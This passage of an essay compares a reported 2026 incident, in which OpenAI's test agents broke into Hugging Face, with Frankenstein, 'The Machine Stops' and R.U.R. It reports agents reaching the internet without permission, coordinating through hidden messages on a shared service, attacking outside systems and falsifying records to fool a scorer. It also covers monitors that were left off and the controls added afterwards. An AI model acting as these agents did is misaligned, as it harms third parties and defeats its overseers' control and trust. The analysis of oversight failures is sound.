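OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, so the two reports differ in emphasis. METR's evidence about motives comes largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reveal everything that produced their behaviour. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, their explanation accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going, which the simpler one does not. The simpler explanation may have spread more easily because stealing an answer key is a tidier story than breaking into a company to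 study a check that did not exist, though reporters in July also had much less information.

People had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. OpenAI's technical report says that in late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a service they shared. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not understand that agents had been communicating.

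Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

The table sets the main features of the incident beside the stories that would have led a reader to expect them.

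| What happened | Story that points to it |
|---|---|
| The makers did not know for about a week what their agents had done | *Frankenstein* |
| Staff saw early faults and let the work go on | "The Machine Stops" |
| Agents meant to work alone organised themselves | *R.U.R.* |
| The agents were trying to pass a test | None |
| They misunderstood the test and gained nothing | None |
| Some agents refused to take part | None |
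| The same model was far less likely to attack under its usual instructions | None |

A reader of *Frankenstein* would expect a maker who was not watching, and OpenAI was not watching closely enough. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on this test. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The reader would also expect the agents to have a grievance, but neither report describes one.

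Further parallels are easy to find. The Creature learns about his origins from Victor's journal, much as the agents learned about their test from a published paper. With so many details on both sides, some were bound to correspond, so even a match this striking is no evidence of Shelley's foresight.

Forster's story fits the weeks before the attack better than the attack itself. Like Forster's characters, who get used to mouldy fruit, OpenAI's staff dealt with each fault as it came and did not see what the faults had in common. The people who first noticed the messages were not the ones who later had to respond, which resembles Forster's specialists, who know less and less about their neighbours' work. But unlike in the story, nobody's life depended on the agents, and people could still intervene. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later locked away the model that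 had done most of the damage.

The analogy with *R.U.R.* works best for coordination. In the play, a ship brings leaflets in which the Robots call on all other Robots to revolt, and Domin regrets having made them so alike. He plans to manufacture Robots of different colours and languages in every country, so that they will never understand each other. OpenAI had tried something similar by keeping its agents apart. METR found that over 90% of the agents already using the message board some hours before the attack quickly joined in.

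Čapek's Robots, however, declare humanity their enemy, while these agents hardly seem to have thought about people at all. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records METR examined, apparently to deceive the scorer, but Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The Robots also revolt to stop working for others, whereas the agents did not revolt and their fault was closer to being unable to stop working.

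Wiener's literal-minded servant is closer to that, but it doesn't quite fit either, because many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway. A few refused, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical. We won't." By contrast, none of Čapek's Robots argues against the killing.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often the model tried to break into the computer systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives ordinary ChatGPT users. Readers expect a fictional character such as the Creature to be the same person in Geneva and in the Arctic. A reader who thinks of an AI model in the same way will ask whether it is good or evil, but it is often more useful to ask how its makers have set it up.

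### Testing an analogy

To tell whether a comparison is useful or only striking, it helps to ask what causes the harm in the story, whether that cause exists in the real case and, if it does, whether the story's remedy applies too.

Most comparisons fail because they match events and leave out causes. "The AI escaped from the laboratory like Frankenstein's monster" describes an event. In the novel, the causes are Victor's neglect and the Creature's loneliness, which need to be considered separately. There was something like neglect in July 2026, so the remedy of watching what one has made applies. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents were lonely, and the companion the Creature asks for would have been a bad remedy, since the agents became much more dangerous once they had found company.

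The comparison with "The Machine Stops" fails at the second question. People in the story die because they cannot live without the Machine and nobody can repair it. Neither was true of OpenAI's tests, so the incident isn't evidence that Forster was right about dependence. Forster's remedy of keeping people who understand the whole system would have helped at OpenAI only if those people also had the authority to stop a test.

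*R.U.R.* shows why the third question is necessary even when a cause matches. Workers who can communicate can organise, so Domin's idea of keeping them strangers to each other is sensible. OpenAI had the same policy, but it failed because the agents shared a service through which they could leave messages. OpenAI has since isolated its agents more thoroughly, and it expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

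The other part of OpenAI's response is training models to recognise when a task is broken or impossible, and to say so or stop. This has no counterpart in the three works. In *R.U.R.* the Robots are the ones who set an impossible task, when they order Alquist to recover the lost formula, and he tells them he cannot do it.
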